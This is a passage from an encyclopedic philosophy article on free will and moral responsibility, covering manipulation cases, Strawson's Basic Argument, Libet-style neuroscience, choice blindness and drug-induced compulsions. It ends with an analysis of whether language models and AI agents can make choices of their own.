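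| He does not exercise intentional agency (Buckareff) | 1 | No |

Compatibilists can combine these replies. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer gives a soft-line reply to Pereboom's argument but accepts that Plum can be responsible in Case 2. Combining replies seems more plausible than giving the same answer to every case, because a sudden intervention in an adult's reasoning differs in many ways from an ordinary life.

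Ernie is therefore a better test of compatibilism than Plum in Case 1. Examples like Paru's are also less helpful here, because De Marco and Cyr doubt that anyone can easily construct a version of Ernie's story in which he meets libertarian conditions but still seems not responsible. Yet the judgement that Ernie is not responsible is not very secure. Diana's plan explains why he exists, but it doesn't affect how he thinks or what he can do. People who are surer that Ernie is not responsible than that anyone could be responsible in a deterministic world have a good reason to reject compatibilism. Those who are less sure about Ernie can reasonably conclude that he is responsible.

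### The Basic Argument

Libertarians can accept everything Pereboom says about Plum and Ernie and answer that our world is not deterministic. The Basic Argument applies to them too. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives several versions, which we can combine as follows:

1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are mentally.
2. To be truly responsible for what you do, you must therefore be truly responsible for the way you are, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
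3. To be truly responsible for the way you are, you must have intentionally made yourself that way.
4. You could have done this only if you already had some preferences, values or ideals to guide your choice.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, you must also be truly responsible for those earlier preferences, values or ideals.
6. You must therefore have chosen them too, guided by still earlier ones, and so on without end.
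7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody can be truly responsible for what they do.

Suppose Mara returns the wallet because she is honest, and she is honest because she resolved at twenty to stop lying to her friends. She resolved to stop because she cared about them and was ashamed of deceiving them. If she is truly responsible for her honesty, she must also be responsible for caring about them and for being capable of shame. Sooner or later we reach traits she got from her genes and early childhood.

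If people had "true" responsibility in Strawson's sense, it would at least make sense to say that eternal torment in hell or bliss in heaven could be a just response to what they had done. He thinks we can understand this idea without believing in heaven or hell. The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will* reproduces an encyclopedia article in which he says, less dramatically, that we have this kind of responsibility if and only if punishment and reward can be fair without any practical justification, such as preventing crime.

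Strawson argues that adding chance does not make someone responsible. He asks why a person is not merely lucky if one of Kane's undetermined efforts of will improves her character. He also denies that she would be responsible if her self stood apart from her character and decided between her motives. On his view, the self must still decide as it does because of the way it is, or partly by chance, and she is not responsible for either.

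Strawson reports that the argument convinced almost all the students he discussed it with over fifteen years, and that only two rejected it. But he thinks that even people who accept it will go on feeling responsible. He imagines someone going to buy a cake with her last ten pounds who finds a person collecting money for Oxfam outside the shop. It seems obvious to her that the choice between buying the cake and donating is entirely up to her, even if she believes in determinism or has just accepted the Basic Argument. Strawson thinks experiences like this are the main source of our belief in true responsibility but cannot show that we have it.

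### Can people gradually make themselves responsible?

The second step is the most controversial. We might agree that people need some responsibility for their characters, but think they can acquire it gradually. Hartman develops this kind of reply in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*. When a child first becomes able to understand moral reasons and act on them, she is slightly responsible for what she does. Her actions help to shape her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for that too. This makes her more responsible for her later actions, until she is a fully responsible adult.

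In Strawson's argument, responsibility for an action must come from responsibility for something earlier. On Hartman's account, it can emerge from conditions for which nobody was responsible, and this stops the regress. The child did not choose her ability to understand moral reasons, but this ability allows her to control her behaviour. Hartman contrasts her luck with that of JoJo, whose upbringing damaged the same ability. He thinks people find the Basic Argument attractive partly because they generalise from bad luck like JoJo's to every kind of luck in one's character.

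Strawson accepts that people can change themselves by effort, and that some try very hard. But he argues that how someone first tries to change, and how far she succeeds, depends on what heredity and experience have already made her. He writes that in the end "luck swallows everything", since even having the kind of character that leads someone to make an effort is a matter of luck.

This answer shows that gradual self-shaping cannot give us responsibility free of luck. But Hartman claims only that luck in how we begin need not prevent us from becoming responsible, and Strawson needs a further reason to reject that. People can acquire many qualities they lacked at the start. For example, a person can become a skilled pianist although she began with no skill and did not choose to have a good ear.

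Hartman adds that our ordinary judgements about luck conflict. Suppose two judges would both take a bribe, but only one happens to be offered one. We tend to blame the judge who takes the bribe more than the one who would have taken it. Yet we also tend to think that nobody can be more blameworthy because of something beyond her control. This thought about control may support Strawson's second step, but our tendency to blame the bribed judge more counts against it. To establish the step, Strawson would have to show which judgement we should give up.

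Hartman also argues that the demand for self-creation goes beyond common sense, so Strawson either sets too high a standard for the responsibility we think we have or describes a kind we never thought we had. This probably does not settle the matter, because many people have believed that God justly sends sinners to hell. The Basic Argument is more convincing about the harshest responses to wrongdoing than about milder ones. If two people turned out differently only because they had different parents and genes, it is hard to see how one could deserve to suffer for ever while the other deserved bliss. But it does not follow that nobody can deserve resentment or criticism, or owe an apology.

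### What sceptics keep

Pereboom and Gregg Caruso are sceptics about the kind of responsibility that involves basic desert. Someone deserves blame in this sense if she deserves it just because she knowingly did wrong, not because blaming her would have good effects. Both think nobody has the control that this kind of responsibility requires, whether or not determinism is true.

Free will skeptics do not deny that people act, deliberate and respond to reasons. In *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, the physicist Carroll (2026) introduces a podcast interview with Caruso about his new book on how people who reject free will can still have love, friendship and good choices. Carroll says that he and Caruso disagree about some terms but hold similar views on the substance. He adds that Caruso does not oppose enforcing the law but thinks that why and how we enforce it may have to change.

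Sceptics can also keep a forward-looking kind of blame. For Pereboom, blaming someone can mean confronting her with what she did and asking her to recognise that it was wrong. The aim is to protect others, repair relationships and help her become a better person. If Mara keeps a wallet out of greed, its owner may ask why she did it and urge her to return the money. This may work because her choice depends on her reasons. If she had kept it because of a compulsion she could not control, blame would be less useful and treatment more appropriate. The differences between greed, coercion and compulsion therefore still matter to a sceptic, though not for deciding who deserves to suffer.

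A common objection is that if only good effects can justify punishment, it might be acceptable to punish an innocent person to deter others. Pereboom and Caruso answer by comparing dangerous criminals with carriers of a serious disease. We may quarantine a carrier to protect other people even though he does not deserve to lose his freedom. But we may not restrict him more than necessary, and we should make his confinement as comfortable as we reasonably can. On this view, we may not lock up a harmless innocent person as an example to others.

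The comparison gives sceptics a reason to treat Chuck and Sally differently. Chuck enjoys killing and will probably kill again, so we may confine him. Once the psychologists have restored Sally's kindness, she is no more dangerous than before, so we have no such reason to confine her. But if a doctor could make Chuck just as kind overnight, a sceptic would see little reason to keep him in prison. Don's family might reply that Chuck still deserves some punishment for what he did.

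## What experiments show about the sources of human choices

Sceptics about responsibility usually agree with their opponents that people act because of what they want, believe and intend. Some experiments seem to cast doubt on even this. If brain processes determine what we do before we are aware of deciding, or if we make up our reasons afterwards, the desires, beliefs and intentions we cite may not be what produces our choices.

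### Brain activity before the urge to move

In 1983, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked a few volunteers to make a simple hand movement whenever they liked, while watching a spot travel round a clock face. After each movement, the volunteers reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements. Researchers detect it by averaging the recordings from many movements.

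*Volition and the Brain*, a later review of the experiment, reports that the build-up began on average 635 milliseconds before the movement, with a range of 225 to 1,200. Other accounts put its start at about 550 milliseconds before the movement (for example, *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016). The volunteers reported feeling the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before they moved. Libet argued that the conscious urge could not have started the process that led to the movement, because a cause has to come before its effect. *The biological function of consciousness* quotes him as saying that the brain "evidently 'decides'" to act, or at least to prepare to act, before the person can report any such decision.

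Yuan (2026) writes in *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI* that many people experience this result as the final blow to free will. Libet did not draw that conclusion. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, he thought that people could still consciously veto a movement after the build-up had begun. But unconscious activity might also come before the veto.

A simpler reply, made in *The performance of mind* (2026), is that Libet's volunteers had consciously decided to move before any build-up began, and only their awareness of exactly when they would move came late. If Mara decides on Monday to return a wallet on Saturday, that decision explains why she goes, even if she doesn't notice what makes her get up from her chair at 10.04 rather than 10.05.

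### Noise that reaches a threshold

Libet's argument also assumes that the brain has begun to carry out a decision when the build-up starts. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of the build-up is random fluctuation. In their model, a quantity x stands for activity in the parts of the brain that start movements. It changes in small time steps according to this equation:

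Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

The model works as follows:

1. At the start of each trial, x is zero.
2. A constant push, I, raises x. It represents the mild pressure to move at some point, since the volunteers know they are there to make a movement.
3. A leak, k, pulls x back down, and pulls harder the higher x is. Schurger and his colleagues set I at 0.11 and k at 0.5, so without any noise x would level off at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22.
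4. Each step also adds a random amount, cξ√Δt, where ξ is a new random number and c sets the size of the noise. Because each disturbance takes a few seconds to fade, x drifts up and down in slow waves.
5. When x reaches a threshold of 0.298, the movement begins. The push alone takes x only to 0.22, so a random upward wave has to do the rest.

The build-up appears because researchers look only at the seconds before a movement. If they recorded the water level at a sea wall and kept only the minute before each overflow, the average of these recordings would show a rise. This would happen even if the waves were random, because they would have discarded all the rises that stopped short of the top.

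Sixteen people took part, but the researchers excluded two from the analysis of brain activity because they showed no build-up. They chose the values of the push, leak and threshold to match how long people waited before moving. With the same values, the model reproduced the shape of the build-up, accounting for 96 percent of the variation in it.

The researchers also tested a new prediction in 150 further trials, in which a click could sound at an unpredictable moment and participants then had to press the button as fast as they could. If activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and people should then respond faster. In the 13 people with usable data, recordings from the half second before the click were more negative before the fastest third of responses than before the slowest third. The readiness potential is also a shift in the negative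 direction. Participants could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect, and the researchers excluded trials in which someone had been about to move anyway.

On this model, the start of the build-up is not a decision, because a similar rise might have faded without any movement. Schurger and colleagues place the brain's commitment to move about 150 milliseconds before the button press, and their participants reported feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before it on average. This removes the gap between the brain's decision and the conscious urge that made Libet's result striking. The urge may therefore come early enough to cause the movement, although this does not show that it does.

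The researchers acknowledged that they had shown only that the build-up could be random fluctuation, and some later results suggest that it includes more. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people waiting for a target on a screen skip the wait whenever they chose, and compared this with skipping on instruction. Brain activity became more uniform from trial to trial before the self-chosen skips. The noise model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that the noise shrinks before such actions, which looks more like preparation than pure chance. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to press a button at their own pace and varied how predictable the result was. They concluded that the build-up reflects what people expect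 their action to bring about.

These findings make it unlikely that the build-up is only noise, but they don't show that Libet's interpretation was right. *Probing for intentions* (2025) tested that interpretation more directly by interrupting people and asking whether they had been preparing to move. The size of the build-up before the question was unrelated to their answers, and the researchers concluded that it does not mark the start of a conscious intention. In *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*, Schurger (2026) re-examined a reported link between the readiness potential and breathing, using the original data and a new set. He found that the link arose only because breathing and the build-up are each tied to the moment of movement. Lining up recordings with movements can therefore mislead researchers in a second way.

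### Choices that matter

People have no reason to flex a wrist now rather than a second later, but praise and blame mostly concern choices for which people have reasons. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared the two kinds of choice in the same 18 people.

The participants first rated charities, then saw them in pairs and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks of trials, the key determined which charity would receive $1,000. In others, both charities would receive $500 whichever key a participant pressed. The screen and the movements were the same in both conditions, but the participant's choice mattered only in the first.

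People took 2.33 seconds on average when the choice mattered and 0.99 seconds when it did not. They chose the charity they had rated higher in 91 percent of the choices that mattered, compared with 52 percent of the arbitrary ones, about what chance would produce. A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices, but the average signal before the choices that mattered did not differ significantly from zero.

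There may have been a weak build-up before the important choices. Five of the 18 participants showed a significant trend of the expected kind before these choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. The main analysis could not rule out a small effect, but a second analysis with a different baseline gave moderate evidence that there was none. The difference between the two kinds of choice does not seem to be due to important choices being slower, because it remained when the researchers compared each participant's faster important choices with their slower arbitrary ones.

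Maoz and colleagues extended Schurger's model to explain the result. They gave each option its own accumulator, and the first to reach a threshold of 0.3 wins. In choices that matter, the race takes place in a part of the brain that responds to the value of the options. In arbitrary choices, it takes place in an area near the top of the head, where the electrode picks up the readiness potential. Dividing each option's push by its leak gives the level it would reach without noise:

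| Type of choice | Level for the higher-rated charity | Level for the other charity | Size of the noise | How often people chose the higher-rated charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters, ratings far apart | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 99% |
| Matters, ratings close | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 83% |
| Arbitrary, ratings far apart | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 54% |
| Arbitrary, ratings close | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 49% |

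When the choice matters, only the higher-rated charity would reach the threshold without noise. When the choice is arbitrary, both would, so noise largely determines which reaches it first.

If this model is roughly right, chance can settle indifferent choices without settling important ones. A random fluctuation may settle which of several identical tins a shopper picks up, but her decision to give to a cancer charity rather than an opera house would depend on what she cares about. The fluctuations are random only in the sense that they are unrelated to her reasons. They could have deterministic causes, so the model is not evidence for the undetermined choices that libertarian accounts of free will require.

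The second row of the table shows that when people had rated two charities almost equally, they chose the lower-rated one about one time in six. Some may have changed their minds, and a single rating is an imperfect measure of what someone values. But noise would also have more influence when two options are nearly equal, so the experiment doesn't rule out chance in choices like Mara's when her conscience and her need for rent money are evenly matched.

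More recent work supports the idea that people's values shape their important choices, but complicates the division between two parts of the brain. Shevlin and Krajbich (2026), in *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, found that the pre-supplementary motor area, the supposed origin of the readiness potential, carries signals of accumulated evidence about value, weighted by where people look. If so, the area does more in important choices than generate noise. Ruff (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, reports that the same kind of accumulation model fits both moral choices and judgements about what one sees, yet the two involve different patterns of brain activity. We therefore cannot infer which brain processes produced someone's behaviour from a model that fits it.

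A Chinese news report, 中国科技网's *面对选择，大脑是如何拍板的* (2026), describes recordings from six patients who already had electrodes deep in their brains for medical reasons. They played a video game in which they chose whether to enter corridors containing treasure and bombs. One area just above the eyes became more active before they took a risk, and another about two centimetres away became more active before they avoided one. When a corridor held only treasure, the first signal dominated almost at once. In harder cases, the two signals alternated several times before the patient decided, and the researchers could predict the choice before the patient acted. The choice is still the patient's own if the signals are part of how the patient weighs treasure against bombs. Similarly, Mara's choice to return a wallet is her own even if a friend who knows her well can predict it.

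The newest study of this kind compares free choices with forced ones, in which people can only accept the one option offered. Баюшкина (2026), in *Ученые обнаружили сходство между свободным и вынужденным выбором*, reports for the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* that similar brain processes produce both, although personal preferences still play a part. This is consistent with the view that the situation can make a choice unfree. For example, a captain who throws his cargo overboard may reason the same way whatever has limited his options.

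### Defending a choice one did not make

Even if people's preferences produce their choices, people may not know which preferences those are. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this in 2005 with a card trick. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, except in three trials, when they secretly handed over the other one. They sometimes asked participants to explain their choice.

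When participants were handed the face they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen, they noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70 percent remained undetected even after the experiment had ended. Some people explained their "choice" by citing features that only the rejected face had. Others cited features of the face they had really chosen, which they were no longer holding. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

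Researchers also compared the explanations people gave for real and swapped choices. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* recounts that these explanations did not differ significantly in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were. We therefore can't tell from the confidence or detail of an explanation whether it describes what led to the choice.

Researchers have found choice blindness with tastes, smells, moral opinions and reports of symptoms, as well as with faces. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* found that poor memory alone is not enough to produce the effect. A swap can also change what people later prefer. Someone who has just defended a political opinion she did not express may move towards it, so the explanation she gave, though false of her first choice, may be partly true of her next one.

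Inner states can still cause choices in these experiments, because the trick takes place after the participant has chosen and cannot affect what produced the choice. She may have picked the first face because she liked its smile, and then defended the second by praising its earrings. Her explanation is false, but her liking for the smile still led to her choice. Davidson's poisoner, who sincerely believes that he acted from mercy, makes a similar mistake about his motive.

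Measuring preferences before a choice is a better way to find out whether they produce it than asking for explanations afterwards. Maoz and his colleagues collected ratings of charities beforehand, and these predicted 99 percent of the easy choices between them. The ratings are self-reports too, but reporting a preference for one charity over another is much simpler than explaining why one chose it, and the ratings passed a test that the explanations in the face experiment failed.

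People may also register more swaps than they report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found signs of covert detection in participants' pupils and behaviour. If participants' bodies respond differently to a swapped choice, they still have some record of what they chose, even when they go on to defend the option they rejected. That makes it harder to treat the original preference as an invention, but it doesn't make the spoken explanation more reliable.

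### When a drug changes what people want

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors and relieve problems with movement. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. The drug changes the patient's internal state, which a rating or an explanation does not, so these cases are evidence of how such a change affects people's choices.

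The largest study of this effect, DOMINION, covered 3,090 patients. Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, describe an interview study in which the raters did not know which drugs a patient was taking. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers chose patients at random during scheduled clinic visits in the United States and Canada, and a drug manufacturer supported the work. The medical news site MDedge reported early results in which 17 percent of patients on agonists had at least one of the four disorders, compared with 7 percent of other patients. Compulsive buying affected 7.2 percent of those on agonists and 2.9 percent of the others, and binge eating affected 5.6 and 1.7 percent.

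The patients were not in a randomised trial, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. Other evidence makes it likely that the drugs are responsible for much of the difference:

- Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found nearly the same rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 percent with agonists and 6.9 percent without. Age at diagnosis had only a minor effect.
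- A Spanish study of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found that the risk rose with the dose.
- Claassen, Kanoff and Wylie (2013), in *Dopamine Agonists and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson’s Disease*, describe clinical reports of behaviour that was unusual for the patient and went away when the doctor stopped or reduced the drug.

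A single interview may miss many cases. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* (2026) cites a study of patients on agonists in which more than half had a period of impaired impulse control within five years. It also notes that few patients mention such problems unless asked. The newest review, *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026), also links the drugs to a high incidence of these disorders.

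Most patients in DOMINION who took an agonist had none of the four disorders, so the drug alone does not explain them. *Characteristics of behavioural addiction in Parkinson's disease patients* compared 32 patients who reported compulsive behaviour with 32 who did not but took equivalent doses of medication. The first group more often said they had sought out new sensations before they became ill. The drug may therefore strengthen an existing tendency in some patients. But this evidence relies on memory, and someone who now gambles every night may remember himself as more adventurous than he was.

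In the same study, 90.6 percent of patients with compulsive behaviour reported at least one psychological feature of addiction, most often positive expectations about what the behaviour would bring. This suggests that many of them are drawn to gambling or shopping, and do not just feel helplessly moved by an alien force. We cannot infer from this whether they regard the acts as their own, since Frankfurt's unwilling addict may also expect pleasure from the drug he wishes he did not want.

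Suppose a retired accountant who has never gambled starts betting heavily a few months after he begins taking a dopamine agonist, and loses interest when his doctor lowers the dose. He places the bets on purpose, so they are his actions. If he hates the urge and hides his bank card from himself, he resembles the unwilling addict. If he welcomes the urge, he is more like the willing one, though a historicist will ask how far the drug changed his values without his having any say. Either way, his wife can fairly expect more of him once a doctor has explained the side effect, because even if he may not be able to stop wanting to bet, he can tell the clinic and let her look after the savings.

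## Artificial systems: whose choices are they?

Engineers can record and alter a computer program's internal states directly, whereas doctors who treat Parkinson's disease can change what a patient wants only crudely and usually by accident. Some philosophers now ask whether a program's internal states can make a choice its own. Most of this discussion concerns large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the AI agents that developers build from them by adding memory, planning and the ability to act. An internal state here is anything that functions as a desire, belief or intention, whether or not the system feels anything.

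### List's conditions

List applies the same standard to machines as to people. He holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which means that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities, or different courses of action that it could take.
- It has causal control, which means that its own intentional states make the difference to what it does.

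List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of how things should be. Critics say language models only produce text that statistically fits their training data. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate beliefs may be very useful for predicting text, so training could produce them as a by-product. He judges alternative possibilities at the level of a system's goals and beliefs, so deterministic circuits do not rule them out.

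List uses two counterfactual tests for whether an intention causally controls an action. The agent would not have performed the action without the intention, and would have performed it again with the same intention in other, similar circumstances. List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee passes both tests as a cause of his raising his arm. The same tests can be applied to an AI agent that books a train rather than a flight because it represents its user as wanting to avoid flying. That representation controls the booking if the agent would have booked the flight without it, and would still book the train if the fares were slightly different.

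Even Mara's compulsion and her implanted wish pass these tests. List says that people who act from compulsion lack free will, but the tests alone do not explain why.

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is too cold. A mechanical description explains this just as well as saying that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, and it is simpler. A chess program that compares the legal moves and plays the best one seems to choose between alternatives. List points out that we can also describe it, without mentioning goals or options, as following a rule that leads from each board position to exactly one next position. He denies that either system has free will, because he thinks we should attribute free will to something only when treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than a description without goals or options.

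List accepts that a system could be so complex that we could not in practice explain its behaviour without treating it as an agent, and that we would have the same reason to attribute free will to it as to people. But a chess program would not gain a new power just because its code had become too long for anyone to follow. List can answer that a good explanation is only evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. In that case, we should look for other evidence too, such as internal states that function as goals and beliefs.

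Sven Nyholm objects that AI systems act only when people prompt them, so we should think of their agency as a collaboration in which humans take the initiative. List compares such systems with hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant part of the time. He adds that a drone could watch a coastline for months and respond to threats that nobody had specified in advance.

List leaves open whether any current system has free will, but the philosopher Frank Martela argues that some already do. *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) discusses Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Martela thinks we can explain their behaviour only by supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this "functional" free will and distinguishes it from "physical" free will,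 in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List avoids this distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

Neither philosopher concludes that such a system is morally responsible. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela calls free will a key condition for responsibility but not a sufficient one. List adds that responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought, which other animals largely lack even if some of them have free will. A drone could meet all three of List's conditions for free will yet be unable to recognise a person's wish to live as a reason not to fire. It would then resemble JoJo, the dictator's son who could not see that his cruelty was wrong, although JoJo has some moral concepts and misapplies them, while the drone has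 none.

### State and chance in a language model

Language models usually produce text with the help of random numbers, and it is possible to calculate how much of the result depends on the model's state. Suppose a shop's assistant program must offer an unhappy customer a refund, a replacement or just an apology. To keep the example simple, assume that each offer is a single token. The program works as follows:

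1. The model turns the customer's message into a score for each option, here 2 for the refund, 1 for the replacement and 0 for the apology.
2. The program converts the scores into probabilities using the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T), where sᵢ is the score of an option and T is a setting called the temperature.
3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below about 0.67 leads to a refund, one between 0.67 and 0.91 to a replacement, and a higher one to an apology.
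4. In a longer reply, it would add the chosen token to the text and repeat the process for the next one.

A low temperature favours the option with the highest score, and a high temperature makes the options more equally likely. To see how this affects the role of the model's state, we can compare the model with a second one that gives the same options the opposite scores because its developers trained it to save the shop money. If each model is equally likely to be answering, we can calculate how much an observer who knows the message and the temperature would learn about the offer by finding out which model it is. We applied the same measure to honest and greedy Mara.

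| Temperature | Refund (score 2) | Replacement (score 1) | Apology (score 0) | Information gained from knowing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.77 bits |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.36 bits |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 0.11 bits |

(Because of rounding, two of the rows add up to 101 percent.)

The scores are the best candidate for the system's own contribution. They depend on the customer's message and on the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. A developer or user normally sets the temperature, and the random number comes from a separate process that does not depend on the message. If two customers send identical messages and one gets an apology while the other gets a refund, nothing in the model's weights or scores explains the difference.

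We can run something like van Inwagen's replays on a language model. If we sent the same message 1,000 times at temperature 1, we would expect about 665 refunds, 245 replacements and 90 apologies. Chance also makes List's tests harder to pass, since a model that favours refunds will give them in only about two thirds of identical cases. At temperature 0.5, the model comes closer to passing the second test.

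Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that random sampling makes a model's output less determinate without making the model its author. Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, argues nearly the opposite, that an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately replace it with a random one. In his example, an agent that always walks in fine weather decides to walk, but a switch then triggers a random choice between walking, cycling, driving and staying put. The random choice takes no account of the agent's reasons for walking, so it is hard to see how it could make the journey more the agent's own.

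Keshet is right about the random number, but this does not show that the output as a whole isn't the system's own. A developer can remove the randomness by making the system always select the option with the highest score. The refund would then depend only on the message and the model, and it would still be an open question whether the choice was the system's own.

In practice, chance often has less influence than in the shop example. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain several models were about each next token. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processed its own replies, its median uncertainty was 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1.74 nats for ordinary web text. An uncertainty of 0.02 nats is roughly that between two options with probabilities of 99.7 and 0.3 percent. They also found that, when given an open-ended prompt, models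 with further training as assistants largely settle on a topic before they produce the first token of a reply. Small uncertainties can still add up over a long reply, and one unlikely token may change the direction of the rest.

### Goals that people set

Even if a model's state determines what it does, people may have supplied everything in that state that matters. The philosopher Tom Cochrane makes this argument in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He thinks a system has agency only if its goals do not depend on a human. AI agents can develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but Cochrane holds that these have no meaning apart from the aims people gave the agents. He compares them to a football player's goal of running past a defender, which would be mere activity without the larger aim of scoring.

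The comparison shows that a sub-goal depends on a larger goal, but it doesn't show that the choice of sub-goal belongs to whoever set the larger one. Suppose a client asks a lawyer to win a case, and the lawyer bribes a juror without telling the client. The client set the larger goal, but the bribe is the lawyer's own choice. Similarly, a company may set an agent a task without choosing the means the agent finds.

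Cochrane could reply that the lawyer also cares about money or success, and that these goals are not the client's. In his view, genuine agents pursue goals to promote what they care about. He thinks living things can generate their own goals because their minds develop out of the processes that keep their bodies alive. AI systems have no such connection to life, so he thinks they are unlikely to care about anything independently.

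This is a more serious objection, but it depends on what caring is. Researchers could test a machine for some of the dispositions that make up caring on Sripada's account, such as resisting the prospect of ceasing to care. But he also includes emotions such as fear and joy, and it is much less clear that a machine could have them. Staying alive also does not explain everything people care about. A mathematician may care more about a proof than about her health. Cochrane can answer that she could not care about the proof without being a creature that has to keep itself alive. But this is a claim about where caring comes from, and he would need to show that it could not arise in another way.

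Keshet's objection is about meaning rather than goals. He compares a language model to a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. He thinks a model's words likewise have meaning only for the people who interpret them. On his view, responsibility requires commitments that an agent can recognise as its own, so responsibility remains with the people and institutions that design and use these systems.

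Keshet bases much of his case on the fact that models learn to predict human text. As Asvin G. and Lindsey point out, developers then train them further on the assistant's replies, often rewarding success at tasks or answers that people prefer. A model may produce an answer because similar answers were rewarded, not only because it resembles what people write. This weakens the comparison with a thermometer, although it doesn't show that the words mean anything to the model.

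### Machines and manipulated people

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä have a different reason for denying that robots can be responsible. Critics often name a capacity that robots lack, and engineers then promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), therefore grant for the sake of argument that a robot could have consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values. They argue that its history would still prevent it from being responsible:

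1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous when it acts on values that it cannot shed and did not arrange to have.
3. A robot needs some initial goal to do anything at all, even to learn. Its designers have to supply this goal, and the robot cannot shed it.
4. Therefore, a robot is not responsible for actions that are rooted in such a goal.

The argument relies on Mele's historicism and compares the robot with Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed to value hard work. Hakli and Mäkelä defend the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), where they also argue that a robot cannot be partly responsible as a member of a group that includes humans.

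Unlike Beth, a new robot has no long-standing values to lose, so Mele's later conditions for excusing manipulated people would not excuse it. Hakli and Mäkelä instead use an earlier passage in which Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot shed. This case is closer to a robot with a fixed goal, but it would not cover a machine that, like Mele's Athena, could shed any value it rejected.

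An obvious reply is that human character also has outside sources, including genes, parents and accidents of circumstance. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this but say the kind of influence is what matters. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with killing and ends up as a peace activist. They doubt that we can imagine such a story about a robot.

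Their answer is not fully convincing. The son presumably rejects his father's values because he already cares about something else, such as other people's suffering. As Watson argued, a person can criticise some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values. Humans also have attitudes that they acquired before they could reflect and can't simply give up, such as an aversion to pain. Evolution rather than an engineer produced these attitudes, but Hakli and Mäkelä can't set them aside for that reason, since they say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. And if a robot could really reflect on its values and adopt those with the best reasons behind them, as they grant, it might be able to change as much as the son did.

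Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar reply in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes the character it wants Claude to have and is used in training. Anthropic points out that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It hopes that Claude can at least have the kind of freedom that comes from acting and thinking in ways that are coherent and rational, that express who Claude is, and that Claude endorses. This is close to a structuralist standard, because it concerns how Claude's attitudes fit together rather than where they came from.

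A character can be one's own even if it was shaped from outside. But developers have much more control over a model's character than parents have over a child's. They can train several versions of a model, compare how they behave and release the one they prefer. If parents could do this with a child, we would worry more about whether the child's values were her own. A model's endorsement of its values does little to remove this worry, because training can produce the endorsement too. Anthropic acknowledges that its training shapes Claude's endorsement of the constitution, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right.

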